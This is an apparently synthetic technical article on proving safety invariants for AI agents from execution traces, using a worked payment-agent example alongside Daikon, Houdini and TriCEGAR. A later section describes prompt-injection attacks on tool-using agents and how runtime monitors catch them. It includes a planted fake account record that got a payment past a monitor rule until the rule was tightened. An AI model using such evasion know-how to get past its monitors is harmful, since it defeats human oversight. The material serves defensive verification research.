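# Learning inductive safety invariants for AI agents from execution traces

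## Invariants, induction and what a trace can show

An inductive invariant is a condition on the state of a system that holds when the system starts and that no single step can break, so it stays true however long the system runs. If it also excludes every unsafe state, it proves the system safe. The method comes from program verification, the study of how to prove that software does what it should. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) applied it to several processes running at the same time. Lamport later credited a 1967 paper by Robert Floyd on single programs as the inspiration.

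An AI agent is a system in which a learned component, the policy, chooses each action based on what it observes. The policy may be a neural network that steers a vehicle, or a language model that reads files and transfers money. Testing such an agent covers only the runs that someone tried. An inductive invariant would cover every run, but a neural network's weights are little help in finding one. Agents do produce many traces, which are recorded sequences of states and actions from single runs. Verification tools already use similar records to generate candidate invariants for short programs, which they then prove, but it is much less clear whether this can work for agents.

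### States, steps and safety

A system's state consists of the values of all variables that affect what can happen next. The transition rule specifies which states can follow a given state in one step. It may permit several successors, so one rule can cover every choice a policy might make and every response the environment might give. A state is reachable if some sequence of permitted steps leads to it from a starting state.

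Lamport's 1977 paper defined a safety property as one stating that something will not happen, and a liveness property as one stating that something must happen, such as a program eventually terminating. The invariants described here establish only safety, and a payment agent that never pays anyone is safe in this sense. Proving liveness requires different techniques.

Take a payment agent whose state is two integers, the account balance b and the sum r that it has reserved for the next payment. It starts at (b, r) = (100, 0) and has two moves:

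- **Reserve x** adds x to r. The rule permits it only if x is not negative and x ≤ b − r.
- **Pay** subtracts r from b and resets r to 0. The rule always permits it.

A state is unsafe if b is below 0. The policy that picks the moves could be a language model or a coin flip. The transition rule allows the moves in any order and with any permitted amount, so a proof about the rule holds for every policy that can only make moves the rule allows.

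An invariant is a condition that is true in every reachable state. The strongest invariant is the set of reachable states itself, which for this agent consists of all integer pairs with 0 ≤ r ≤ b ≤ 100. The agent can reach any of these states by reserving 100 − b, paying, and then reserving r, and no move leads out of the set. The set contains 5,151 states, few enough for a computer to visit every one. If the starting balance can be any number, or if the state has a few dozen variables instead of two, a computer can no longer visit them all, and a proof has to work without listing the reachable states.

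### The three proof conditions

Let Init(s) mean that s is a starting state, Next(s, s′) that the transition rule permits a step from s to s′, and Safe(s) that s is not unsafe. A proof of safety needs a condition Inv that satisfies three requirements for all states s and s′:

- **Start:** Init(s) ⇒ Inv(s)
- **Preservation:** Inv(s) ∧ Next(s, s′) ⇒ Inv(s′)
- **Safety:** Inv(s) ⇒ Safe(s)

A condition that meets the start and preservation requirements is an inductive invariant. It is useful when it also meets the safety requirement. For example, the condition "true" is inductive for every system because it holds in every state, but it can't be used to prove anything about a system.

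Suppose that a run visits the states s₀, s₁, ..., sₙ. The start requirement gives Inv(s₀). Preservation guarantees that if Inv holds in one state, it holds in the next, so applying it n times gives Inv(sₙ), and the safety requirement then gives Safe(sₙ). This works for any n. The University of Washington's *Lecture 4*, on transition systems, presents the argument as a formal induction on path length and concludes that checking an inductive invariant requires reasoning only about single steps rather than whole runs.

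The price is that preservation ranges over every state that satisfies Inv, including states that no run can ever get to.

### True but not inductive

For the payment agent, the safety property b ≥ 0 holds in every reachable state but is not inductive. The state (10, 50) satisfies it, and from there the move "pay" leads to (−40, 0). No run reaches (10, 50), because the limit on reservations keeps r from exceeding b. But assuming only b ≥ 0 does not constrain r, so a proof from that assumption must also cover a reservation of 50 against a balance of 10.

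The remedy is to strengthen the candidate until it excludes such states. The condition 0 ≤ r ≤ b is strong enough, as a check of the start and of both moves confirms:

- At the start, (100, 0) satisfies 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 100.
- After "reserve x", b is unchanged and the new reservation is r + x. This is not negative, because neither r nor x is, and it is at most b, because x ≤ b − r.
- After "pay", the new balance is b − r, which is at least 0 because r ≤ b. The new reservation is 0, so it lies between 0 and the new balance.

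Since 0 ≤ r ≤ b implies b ≥ 0, the safety requirement holds as well, and the agent can never overdraw the account.

The original candidate, b ≥ 0, can also be proved if r ≤ b is proved first, because the balance after a payment is b − r, which is then at least 0. The condition r ≤ b is inductive by itself, but it does not guarantee safety on its own because it admits the unsafe state (−5, −10). *LimICE* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds invariants for program loops as a similar ordered sequence of lemmas. Each lemma only has to hold after a step from states that satisfy the lemmas before it, which is an easier requirement than preservation in isolation.

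The problem with b ≥ 0 is typical. Lamport (2018) remarks in *Using TLC to Check Inductive Invariance* that the invariants people care about are seldom inductive as they stand. The University of Washington's notes give a geometric example. A robot starts at (0, 5) on a grid and moves only north or southeast, so it never enters a circle of radius 3 around the origin. "Outside the circle" is an invariant, but a step north from (0, −4) breaks it, so the proof needs the stronger condition x + y ≥ 5.

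Every safe system has an inductive invariant, because its set of reachable states is one. Feldman (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Learning Inductive Invariants*, notes that when the state is a fixed list of true-or-false variables, a formula for such an invariant exists if and only if the system is safe, but that for systems with infinitely many states, the language of formulas may be too weak to express any such invariant.

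### What traces supply

Here is a short trace of the payment agent, which reserves 30, pays, reserves 50 and pays again:

(100, 0) → (100, 30) → (70, 0) → (70, 50) → (20, 0)

Every state in a trace is reachable, because the agent reached it. A candidate that fails in even one of these states is therefore not an invariant, and dynamic invariant detection filters long lists of candidates this way. The candidates that remain are called likely invariants, which are conditions that held in all recorded traces but that nobody has proved.

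The surviving candidates here include b ≥ 20, b ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ r ≤ b. The condition b ≥ 20 is false in general, and the next sizable payment will violate it. The condition b ≥ 0 holds on every run but is not inductive, because a step from (10, 50) violates it. No run reaches (10, 50), so even a million more traces would not distinguish b ≥ 0 from 0 ≤ r ≤ b, which is inductive.

Traces also reflect the policy that produced them. If the agent has never needed to reserve more than 50, then r ≤ 50 fits the traces as well as r ≤ b does, and will continue to until the agent receives a larger invoice.

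Testing directly whether the system preserves a candidate invariant requires starting it in arbitrary states that satisfy the candidate, including unreachable ones. Lamport tried this with TLC, a tool that explores the states of a formal specification. The main obstacle was the number of possible starting states. A model of the bakery algorithm, a method by which processes take turns, had about 1.6 × 10¹³ type-correct combinations of values with three processes and numbers up to 4. TLC could check an ordinary invariant on this model in about ten minutes, but it could not compute a set that large. Lamport therefore chose starting states at random. Three of the five specifications tested were Lamport's own, written years earlier with invariants Lamport then believed were inductive. The random test showed that none of the three was inductive.

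Such a test can only refute, and a run that finds no error "proves nothing", in Lamport's words. Lamport considers the most interesting errors to be those that weaken an inductive invariant into a non-inductive one that still holds in every reachable state, because ordinary invariance checking cannot detect them. Weakening 0 ≤ r ≤ b to b ≥ 0 is an error of this kind. An agent's deployment logs cannot expose such errors, because they contain no steps from unreachable states. Someone with a simulator can place the agent in (10, 50) by hand, but only if they think to try that state.

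### Guess and check

Traces can suggest a candidate invariant but cannot prove it, so verification tools pair a learner, which proposes candidates, with a checker, which tests the three requirements against the transition rule. The checker is usually an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical and arithmetical formula has a solution. To test whether "pay" preserves b ≥ 0, the solver looks for integers with b ≥ 0 and b − r < 0. Solutions exist, such as b = 10 and r = 50, so "pay" does not preserve b ≥ 0. The corresponding search for 0 ≤ r ≤ b has no solution, which proves that "pay" preserves it.

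The learner need not be reliable for this to work. If the checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts a candidate that violates one of the three requirements, a wrong guess only wastes time. Finding a candidate is also the harder task, and it falls to the learner, whose mistakes are harmless. Gurfinkel (2019), in *Machine Learning and Invariant Synthesis*, points out that no algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every safe system, while checking a given candidate is often decidable. Checking is decidable, for example, when the rules use only linear arithmetic, as the payment agent's do.

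Language models have proved good at guessing loop invariants. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) paired GPT-4.1 with the C verification tool Frama-C and solved 445 of 460 single-loop programs. Of the 2,141 successful runs, 1,259 were right at the first guess and the other 882 needed at least one round of correction. Fan and colleagues, who used an SMT solver to check invariants proposed by a language model, solved 349 of 367 problems with linear arithmetic and 47 of 50 with nonlinear arithmetic.

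The models also propose conditions that, like b ≥ 0, are true in every run but not inductive. In one of the programs that Li and colleagues discuss, a variable a goes up or down by 1 in each of m rounds, and the task is to prove −m ≤ a ≤ m at the end. When told only that its invariants were correct but insufficient, the model proposed −m ≤ a ≤ m itself. This holds throughout every run, but an increment from a state with a = m and a round still to go would break it. The invariant that works relates a to the number of rounds completed so far. In another program, the model weakened its candidate after a failed preservation check. Every step preserves the new condition, but it is too weak to prove the goal.

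Soundness does not guarantee that the search will end, and it covers only the transition rule given to the checker. If the real payment service can execute one payment twice and the rule omits this, the proof of 0 ≤ r ≤ b is valid for the rule but does not apply to the service. The benchmarks avoid this problem because the program text determines the transition rule exactly, but agents seldom come with such a text.

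### Invariants as classifiers

*Verification as Learning Geometric Concepts* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2013) formalizes guessing an invariant from samples as classification, a standard machine learning task. A state is good if it is reachable and bad if it can lead to a violation. In a safe system no state is both, and an invariant strong enough to prove safety is a classifier that is true of every good state and false of every bad one. The strongest such invariant is true of only the good states, and the weakest is true of every state that isn't bad.

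For the payment agent, the strongest invariant is 0 ≤ r ≤ b ≤ 100. A state is bad if b < 0 or if r > b, since paying when r > b overdraws the account. The weakest sufficient invariant is therefore b ≥ 0 and r ≤ b. The condition 0 ≤ r ≤ b is between these two in strength.

Sharma and colleagues collected good samples by running the program. The traces of a safe system contain no bad samples, so they found those by working backwards from the assertion in the program text to the states that violate it after at most one more pass through the loop. Their learner separates the two kinds of sample with lines (hyperplanes when there are more variables), repeatedly picking the line that separates the most remaining pairs of a good and a bad sample, until no pairs are left. One test program copies i into x and j into y, then lowers x and y together until x is 0; if i equals j, y should also end at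 0. They generated 18 good and 24 bad samples for it, and one version of the learner took 0.09 seconds to find i + y = x + j, which is inductive and proves the claim. They verified 18 of 19 benchmark programs, one of them only on the assumption that its inputs are positive. The program they could not verify needed an invariant that uses the notion of an even number, which no combination of linear inequalities can express.

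Learning theory guarantees that, given enough independent samples, this kind of classifier will with high probability be right about almost all states. Sharma and colleagues concede that the assumptions behind this guarantee are very difficult or impossible to meet in practice. Being right about almost all states would still not be enough, because a single permitted step out of the condition invalidates the proof. They therefore passed every candidate to a theorem prover.

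A candidate can classify every good and bad state correctly and still not be inductive, because labels on single states don't show whether a transition from one state to the next preserves it. For the payment agent, the candidate 0 ≤ b ≤ 100 and r ≤ b is true of every good state and false of every bad one. But it is also true of (100, −50), which is neither reachable nor dangerous, and "pay" leads from there to (150, 0), which the candidate excludes.

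The checker cannot repair this by supplying another label either. *Horn-ICE Learning for Synthesizing Invariants and Contracts* (D'Souza, Ezudheen and colleagues, 2017) restates Pranav Garg and colleagues' argument for this. When the start or safety requirement fails, the checker can return one state with its correct label, but when preservation fails, it can return only an implication pair. The pair consists of a state where the candidate holds and a successor where it fails, and any new candidate that accepts the first state must also accept the second. For (100, −50) and (150, 0), there are two ways to comply, and both succeed. Adding r ≥ 0 excludes (100, −50) and gives the strongest invariant, while dropping b ≤ 100 admits (150, 0) and gives the weakest sufficient one.

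Sharma and colleagues described an extension of their algorithm for such pairs but did not need it in their experiments on small programs, where a modest number of labelled samples was enough to find an invariant. Garg and colleagues built the ICE learning framework to use these pairs. *Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference* (2019) proves that exact learning from them is, in general, harder than exact learning from positive and negative examples.

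## Describing the agent and its logs as states and steps

The payment agent's transition rule was given in full, but a deployed agent comes with only a model, some software and a collection of logs. The analyst has to decide which variables make up the agent's state and whether to include the policy in the transition rule. These decisions limit what any later proof can establish.

### Where the policy sits

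The transition rule can include the policy as a known function. The rule then describes the closed loop, which is the policy and its environment as one system, and permits only the actions the policy would choose. Suppose the payment agent's policy pays whenever r is not 0, and otherwise reserves 50, or the whole balance if that is smaller. Then r ≤ 50 is an inductive invariant of the closed loop, because paying resets r to 0 and reserving from r = 0 raises it to at most 50.

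Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, treated language models this way in small simulated tasks, such as crossing a 4 × 4 grid of slippery ice without falling into a hole. Their tool writes the current state into a prompt, queries the model for an action, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this until no new states appear. Storm, a program that analyses probabilistic models, then computes the exact probability of reaching an unsafe state. The finished list of states is the strongest invariant of that closed loop. The method needs a finite model of the environment, one query per reachable state, and a policy whose answer depends only on the current state. The researchers also had to fix the random seeds so that a given prompt always produced the same answer. The result no longer applies once the developer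 updates the model. If a policy has infinitely many possible inputs, a checker has to analyse the network itself instead of querying it state by state.

Another option is to leave out the policy and permit every action that the surrounding software would accept, as the rule for the payment agent did. For a language model, this software is the harness, which holds the agent's state and executes its tool calls. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, describes a model's reply as "a request, not a decision". *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) combines model outputs, random numbers, clock times and the order in which agents act into one arbitrary sequence, called an oracle trace. A proof that covers every such sequence holds for any model, including future ones. But it can establish only what the harness enforces, so the condition r ≤ 50 is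 no longer provable, because some other policy could reserve 60. It is also impossible to prove that the agent pays the right supplier unless the harness checks the payee.

If nobody can write down a transition rule, the whole system is a black box known only through samples of its behaviour. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) uses agent traces to fit a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one, with fixed probabilities. The fitted chain can be used to estimate, for example, the probability that a run succeeds within ten steps. Samples can support statistical claims about runs that resemble the recorded ones, but they cannot prove that r ≤ b in every run.

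Treating the policy as an arbitrary choice gives the most durable proof when the harness can enforce the property. This doesn't work for a car, which has to be able to turn its wheel, because some policy would steer it into a wall. The car's safety depends on what its actual policy does, so the policy has to be part of the rule.

### When a log is not a state

A log contains only what someone chose to record, which may be less than the full state. For language-model agents, it can omit much of the state, because the next action may depend on the whole conversation so far. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* that the full history is sufficient for the agent by construction but grows at every step. If the history is the state, no state ever recurs, and a tool that lists reachable states will not finish unless the length of the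 run is limited.

Chittepu and colleagues therefore searched for short programs that compute a compact state from the previous compact state, the last action and the new observation. In text-based simulations, this cut the average input to the model by up to 71% in ALFWorld and 57% in ScienceWorld, with no systematic difference in task success. However, they selected programs for preserving task success, so a program could drop a fact that seldom affects success but matters for safety, such as an unpaid reservation, without lowering its score.

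Even a full conversation can leave out part of the state. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) describes a harness that builds the model's input from the conversation and from stored material that can change between interactions. Two runs with identical conversations can continue differently if a memory file has changed or a tool has been updated. The record may also be incomplete or wrong. Joshi describes harnesses that replace old conversation with a summary when it no longer fits, and includes errors stored as "completed" in a list of cases to test. Joshi's own harness stored a reply that had been cut off as if it were complete.

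The payment agent shows how much a single missing variable can matter. Suppose the service logs balances but not reservations, so that the earlier trace becomes:

100 → 100 → 70 → 70 → 20

The invariant 0 ≤ r ≤ b cannot be expressed, because r is not among the variables. No condition on b alone can replace it, as a short argument shows:

- Such a condition cannot distinguish (100, 0) from (100, 101), since the balance is the same.
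- It must be true of (100, 0), the starting state, so it is also true of (100, 101).
- "Pay" leads from (100, 101) to (−1, 0), so preservation requires the condition to be true there too, but the safety requirement forbids this.

Neither more data nor a better learner would help. But if the log includes the amount of each reservation, we can rebuild r by keeping a running total and resetting it at each payment. *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+* (Lamport and Merz, 2017) gives rules for adding such history variables to a specification without changing the behaviour it describes. The rebuilt total is correct only if the log contains every reservation, including those made by other programs.

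Logs sometimes show that the state is missing a variable. In the trace above, a balance of 70 that follows 100 stays at 70, while a balance of 70 that follows 70 drops to 20. The next balance depends on the previous balance as well as the current one, so b is not a full state. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* tests for this by comparing a chain in which the next label depends only on the current label with one in which it depends on the last two. If the second chain improves the fit enough to justify its extra parameters, the labels do not behave like states. Passing the test is weak evidence for a safety proof, because a hidden variable that matters once in ten thousand steps would hardly affect the fit.

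In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) try to recover hidden states from the traces. They recorded 20 runs of an agent on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable Linux machines and had a language model sort the commands and outputs into categories. The Alergia algorithm then arranged the resulting sequences in a tree and merged points after which the runs continued similarly. The merged states can reflect history that no single observation reveals. But if two situations differ only in an outcome that has not happened yet, the algorithm has no basis for separating them.

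### Learning abstract states with TriCEGAR

When the log contains the relevant variables, they usually have too many combinations of values to handle individually. Predicate abstraction groups together states that satisfy the same conditions from a chosen list. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, January 2026) proposed learning these conditions from agent logs instead of having developers write them.

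At each tool call, their prototype records the tool, its arguments and results, and a snapshot of variables that the developer has selected. It then builds a decision tree in which each node tests one variable, for example whether the agent has written any files, and each leaf is an abstract state. To choose a test π for a set of snapshots B, it maximizes the information gain about the next tool call:

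IG(B, π) = H(B) − (|B₁|/|B|) · H(B₁) − (|B₀|/|B|) · H(B₀)

Here B₁ and B₀ are the snapshots that pass and fail the test, and H is the entropy of the next tool call, which measures how unpredictable that call is. In the full payment trace, the next actions are reserve, pay, reserve and pay, so H(B) is 1 bit. Splitting on r > 0 separates the two actions perfectly, so the gain is 1 bit and the tree stops growing with two abstract states.

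The tree summarizes well how the agent picks its tools, but it does not help to prove safety. The leaf r > 0 contains both (70, 50), where paying is harmless, and (10, 50), where paying overdraws the account. Separating them requires the test r ≤ b, which compares two variables, and the tree tests only one at a time. Even if the tree could use this test, training would not favor the split, because it would not improve the prediction of the next tool call.

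The prototype uses the abstracted traces to estimate a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probabilities of the next states for each state and action. It estimates the probability that using tool a in state s leads to s′ as the share of such uses in the traces that did so. Like a proof for arbitrary policies, the model leaves the choice of tool open, but its outcome probabilities come from samples. Storm then computes the highest probability of eventual success and the lowest probability of eventual failure over all ways of choosing tools. Both figures describe favourable choices, whereas a safety guarantee for any policy would need the highest probability of failure. The model also omits every transition that is absent from the log, so it cannot include a failure that was never recorded.

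Koohestani and colleagues tested the prototype on an agent that reads and writes files. They generated 1,000 baseline traces from randomized file operations and 1,000 test traces with injected anomalies, such as extreme lengths, unbalanced numbers of reads and writes, or malformed paths. The prototype flags a run when the run's likelihood under the learned model is unusually low. It detected anomalies in length and in the ratio of reads to writes, but raised many false alarms about the ratio. The researchers attribute these false alarms to abstract states that are too coarse.

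Koohestani and colleagues intend to fix this with refinement, which their prototype did not yet include. TriCEGAR is named after counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), a method that starts with coarse groups of states and splits them whenever the grouping has produced a spurious counterexample. They left the probabilistic version of this method to future work, along with tests on the meaning of text and the automatic translation of high-level properties into the model's terms.

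TriCEGAR treats a counterexample as spurious if no recorded trace supports it, whereas ordinary CEGAR does so only if the real system cannot carry it out. If the payment agent has never overdrawn its account, TriCEGAR counts a counterexample that ends in an overdraft as spurious, even if the next large invoice would cause one. Koohestani and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no guarantee about unobserved runs. The learned conditions could still be used to build candidate invariants, but proving them would require a transition rule from a source other than the log.

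### What recorded attacks allow a monitor to detect

A runtime monitor is software that checks conditions during a run and may block an action. It does less than a proof, but it also depends on what the trace contains. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* by replaying published traces through an existing monitor, MonPoly, without running any agent. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text is planted to hijack an agent, and STAC, a set of 483 attacks in which a series of harmless-looking tool calls ends in a harmful one. Each of their five rules requires prior approval for one type of risky action: destroying data, disabling protection, making payments, sending data out, and operating devices or changing settings.

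In AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and 36 of 123 runs without an attack (29.3%). On STAC, they flagged the final harmful step in 347 chains (71.8%).

On AgentDojo, these rules did not depend on history as intended. None of its 6,899 GPT-4o runs contains an approval, because each run has a single user message at the start and the user cannot approve anything later. The rules therefore flag every risky type of action, as a list of keywords would. An approval is part of the state that the rules depend on, as r was for the payment agent, and no monitor can recover it from these traces.

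The monitor could use relevant history when the traces contained it. Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs that make the same three calls, to read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. In the legitimate run, the payee appears in the transaction history, while in the attack, the payee's account number appears only in the text of an email. In 25 harmless banking runs, a rule that flags only payees absent from earlier account data raised 6 false alarms, compared with 11 when every payment was flagged. The rule also caught fewer successful attacks, 70.0% instead of 79.2%. The sample of 25 is small, but across 700 harmless runs from many models, the refined rule removed 75 false alarms.

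But an attacker can write to this history. When the researchers planted one line formatted like an account record, the rule accepted the attacker's account in 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged. They then changed the rule to accept a payee only if it came from the result of a lookup the agent had actually made. After this change, the planted line failed in every run, with no loss of detection and no extra false alarms.

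Kekatos and colleagues propose that future traces record twelve fields for each event, including a timestamp, an approval identifier and the state before and after the action. The before and after states would also give an invariant learner actual steps to learn from. Approvals are missing from these attack benchmarks, but not from agent logs in general. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose rules require confirmation, 1,039 of 1,980 runs contain an approval before the agent changes any data. The study measured only whether a rule fires on a recorded run, so it does not show how a live agent would respond to being blocked.

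### Proving the wrong property

Someone also has to define which states are unsafe, and a valid proof of safety may not rule out a danger that the definition omits. For example, the proof that b never falls below 0 also holds for a payment agent that sends the entire balance to a fraudster. In the STAC replay, 136 chains ended in a harmful action outside the five risky types, such as editing a spam rule or a calendar entry. A proof that an agent never takes an action of those five types without approval would not rule out any of these harmful actions.

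People tend to notice when a safety property is too strict, because the proof fails or the agent cannot do its job. A property that is too weak can go unnoticed because it makes the proof easier. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports such a case in cryptographic software that AI coding agents wrote and proved. A routine in FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme, always encoded two bits per coefficient, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. Every proof went through, and only tests with known answers for the larger versions exposed the error.

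Language models can write both specifications and programs, but they often make this kind of error in their specifications. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, a 2026 audit of verified code generation, found that Claude's faulty specifications mostly had errors of meaning rather than syntax, and that missing constraints were more common than incorrect ones. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026), 150 of 188 generated specifications were logically equivalent to a reference version and 3 were incorrect. That is far better than the 24.8% semantic accuracy cited for GPT-4o in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), although GPT-4o's task was to formalize planning problems. Both figures depend on a reference that someone had already written, which an agent's deployer seldom has.

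Errors in the description of the system may be even more common. Fonseca and colleagues found sixteen bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs (*An empirical study on the correctness of formally verified distributed systems*, 2017). Two were in the specifications, and the largest group came from false assumptions about the unverified components around the proved code. For a payment agent, one such assumption is that the logged balance matches the actual balance.

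## Proposing invariants from traces: dynamic detection

Once a log contains the right variables, dynamic invariant detection can propose candidate conditions to prove. A program generates a long list of simple conditions, tests each one against the recorded states and discards those that fail. The best-known tool is Daikon, which Ernst, Perkins and colleagues (2007) describe in *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*. They built it for ordinary software, but it also accepts tables of values from other sources, so an agent's log could serve as input.

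### How Daikon works

Daikon goes from a running program to a list of likely invariants in six steps:

1. It adds code to the program that writes out the values of variables at chosen points, usually where a procedure begins and ends.
2. It fills 75 templates, such as x ≥ a, x ≤ y and y = ax + b, with suitable combinations of variables. It also derives new variables, such as the array element at a given index.
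3. It tests the candidates on the recorded states and drops each one the first time it fails.
4. It suppresses candidates that follow from others. If x > y holds, for example, there is no need to check or report x ≥ y. This and similar shortcuts reduce the number of candidates to check by 99%.
5. It estimates how likely each survivor would be to hold by chance in random data, and keeps those for which this probability is below a threshold that the user sets.
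6. It reports the rest as likely invariants.

Here is a new trace of the payment agent, which reserves 30, pays, reserves 20 and pays again:

(100, 0) → (100, 30) → (70, 0) → (70, 20) → (50, 0)

The conditions r = 0 and b + r = 100 fail in the second state, and b = 100 fails in the third. Where a template contains a constant, the detector fits it to the data, so the lowest balance gives b ≥ 50 and the largest reservation gives r ≤ 30. The candidates that survive all five states include:

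- b ≥ 50, b ≥ 0, b ≤ 100, and "b is a multiple of 10"
- r ≥ 0, r ≤ 30, and "r is a multiple of 10"
- r ≤ b

Four of these (b ≥ 0, b ≤ 100, r ≥ 0 and r ≤ b) hold in every run. The other four only describe the amounts the agent happened to pay.

The test for coincidence does not reliably separate the two groups. If the last digit of a balance were random, all five balances would be multiples of 10 with probability 1 in 100,000. If r and b were equally likely to be in either order, r ≤ b would hold in all five states with probability 1 in 32. With a threshold of 1%, the test would keep the false condition that balances are multiples of 10 and drop r ≤ b, which the safety proof needs. A longer trace would let r ≤ b pass, but it would also strengthen the evidence for the false condition, because this agent habitually uses round numbers.

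Ernst and colleagues give a similar example from a Java class that implements a stack. Daikon reported that the stack never contains a null element. The class allows null elements, but its tests never add one. Ernst and colleagues still consider the report useful because it shows the programmer a gap in the tests.

Daikon also compares values at the end of a procedure with values at the start. From the two payments in the trace, it could propose that paying sets r to 0 and lowers b by the old value of r, which is the transition rule for "pay". But such a guess is only a likely invariant, so a proof that relied on it might not apply to the payment service.

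### Deleting what a step can break: Houdini

Houdini is an algorithm that extracts a proved invariant from a list of candidates. It joins the candidates with "and" into one condition. The checker then searches for a starting state that violates a candidate, or a step from a state that satisfies every candidate to one that doesn't. Houdini deletes the violated candidates and repeats the check on the rest until the checker proves that no such state or step exists.

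Suppose that the detector reports all eight candidates for the payment agent. The starting state (100, 0) satisfies them all, so only steps can cause deletions:

| Step from a state that satisfies all remaining conjuncts | Conjunct deleted |
|---|---|
| Pay: (50, 30) → (20, 0) | b ≥ 50 |
| Reserve 10: (100, 30) → (100, 40) | r ≤ 30 |
| Reserve 5: (100, 0) → (100, 5) | r is a multiple of 10 |
| Pay: (100, 5) → (95, 0) | b is a multiple of 10 |

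The last deletion depends on the one before it, because as long as r has to be a multiple of 10, subtracting it from b keeps b a multiple of 10.

No step breaks any of the four remaining conjuncts. Both moves preserve 0 ≤ r ≤ b, as the first proof for this agent showed, and neither can raise the balance above 100. Together the conjuncts are equivalent to 0 ≤ r ≤ b ≤ 100. This is the agent's strongest invariant, and finding it took only five recorded states and a checker.

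Houdini always returns the largest inductive subset of the candidates, because it never deletes a member of any subset I whose conjunction is inductive. If it did, every member of I would still be on the list just before the first such deletion, so a step that caused the deletion would have to start in a state that satisfies all of I. Since I is inductive, its members all hold in every initial state and still hold after such a step, so neither an initial state nor a step could have caused the deletion. The order of deletions therefore does not affect the result. Houdini deletes each candidate at most once, so it finishes as long as each check does.

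This also means that if Houdini's answer is too weak to prove safety, no other selection from the same list can prove it. Suppose the templates compare variables only with constants, so r ≤ b is never a candidate. Houdini then also deletes b ≥ 0, because paying leads from (10, 50) to (−40, 0). It ends with b ≤ 100 and r ≥ 0, which is inductive but allows an overdraft. The step from (10, 50) is a counterexample that could guide a repair, but Houdini can only delete conjuncts. Inventing the missing one from such a counterexample requires a learner of the kind ICE provides.

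Suppressing redundant candidates before running Houdini can cause the same failure. The conditions r ≤ 30 and b ≥ 50 together imply r ≤ b, so a detector that suppresses implied candidates would omit r ≤ b. Houdini would then delete r ≤ 30 and b ≥ 50, leaving no limit on r. It is safer to run Houdini on the full list and then remove redundant conditions from the result.

A detector can also get the constants wrong. The largest value of r in the trace is 30, so a detector that reports only the tightest bound proposes r ≤ 30, which is false, and misses r ≤ 100, which is true. In this example the omission does no harm, because r ≤ b and b ≤ 100 together imply r ≤ 100. Without such a substitute, a proof that needs the looser bound would fail.

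### Proving what the detector finds

Nimmer and Ernst (2001), in *Static verification of dynamically detected program invariants*, combined Daikon with ESC/Java, which checks conditions against Java source code without running it. Daikon proposed the conditions, which saved programmers the tedious work of writing them, and ESC/Java checked whether they always held. Ernst and colleagues report that in experiments with this combination, ESC/Java could prove over 95% of Daikon's proposals, and Daikon found over 90% of the conditions needed for verification.

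Later results on other programs were far less favourable. Liu, Zhang and Li (2024), in *Automated Invariant Generation for Solidity Smart Contracts*, studied smart contracts, which are blockchain programs often used to hold and transfer money. These suit dynamic detection because the blockchain stores every transaction since the contract was deployed. Their earlier tool, InvCon, used Daikon to find likely invariants. Its successor, InvCon+, adds templates designed for contracts, such as one that sums all account balances. It then passes the candidates that the transactions don't rule out to a procedure based on Houdini.

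They tested both tools on 361 contracts for ERC20, a standard for digital tokens, with at most 200 transactions per contract. To measure how much the tools found, they compiled a list of the invariants that such contracts normally satisfy:

| Tool | Invariants per contract | Share proved | Share of the standard list found | Seconds per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvCon | 413 | 9.5% | 19% | 14 |
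| InvCon+, detection only | 481 | 9.4% | 63% | 15 |
| InvCon+, detection and Houdini | 22 | 100% | 61% | 21 |
| InvCon+, with implications | 46 | 100% | 80% | 250 |

More than nine in ten of the likely invariants were not proved. The lower rows show 100% because those versions report only what they have proved. The more informative result is that Houdini reduced the list from 481 conditions to 22 and lost almost none of the standard invariants.

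The last row shows one way to go beyond simple conjuncts. When a contract transfers tokens, the sender's balance normally falls by the amount sent, but not if an account sends tokens to itself. Daikon would discard the condition after one such transaction. InvCon+ keeps it and tries it as the conclusion of an implication, adding further premises if the proof fails. In Liu and colleagues' running example, it proves that the balance falls by the amount sent if the two accounts differ and the recipient's address is not zero. InvCon+ also removes redundant conditions only after verification, partly so that it has more conditions from which to build such implications.

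Longer histories helped only up to a point. On ten contracts with long histories, the version of InvCon+ without implications found hardly any more standard invariants after 400 transactions, and the full version stopped improving after about 2,200. Beyond that, the templates limit which invariants it can find. InvCon+ missed a flaw in which a programmer had typed "not equal" instead of "equal", which let everyone except the authorized account stop all transfers. No template covered the rule, and the history already contained calls that exploited the mistake.

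### Mined invariants against real attacks

Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals*, collected 28 real attacks on Ethereum contracts and, for each, wrote a condition that makes the contract reject the malicious transaction. All 28 conditions blocked the attacks when replayed, but this is partly a result of selection, since they failed to write a suitable condition for 25 other attacks. They then checked whether automatic tools could find the same 28 conditions. InvCon produced candidates for 13 of the contracts and InvCon+ for 24, but neither found any of the 28. FLAMES, a language model trained to write such conditions from source code, found two.

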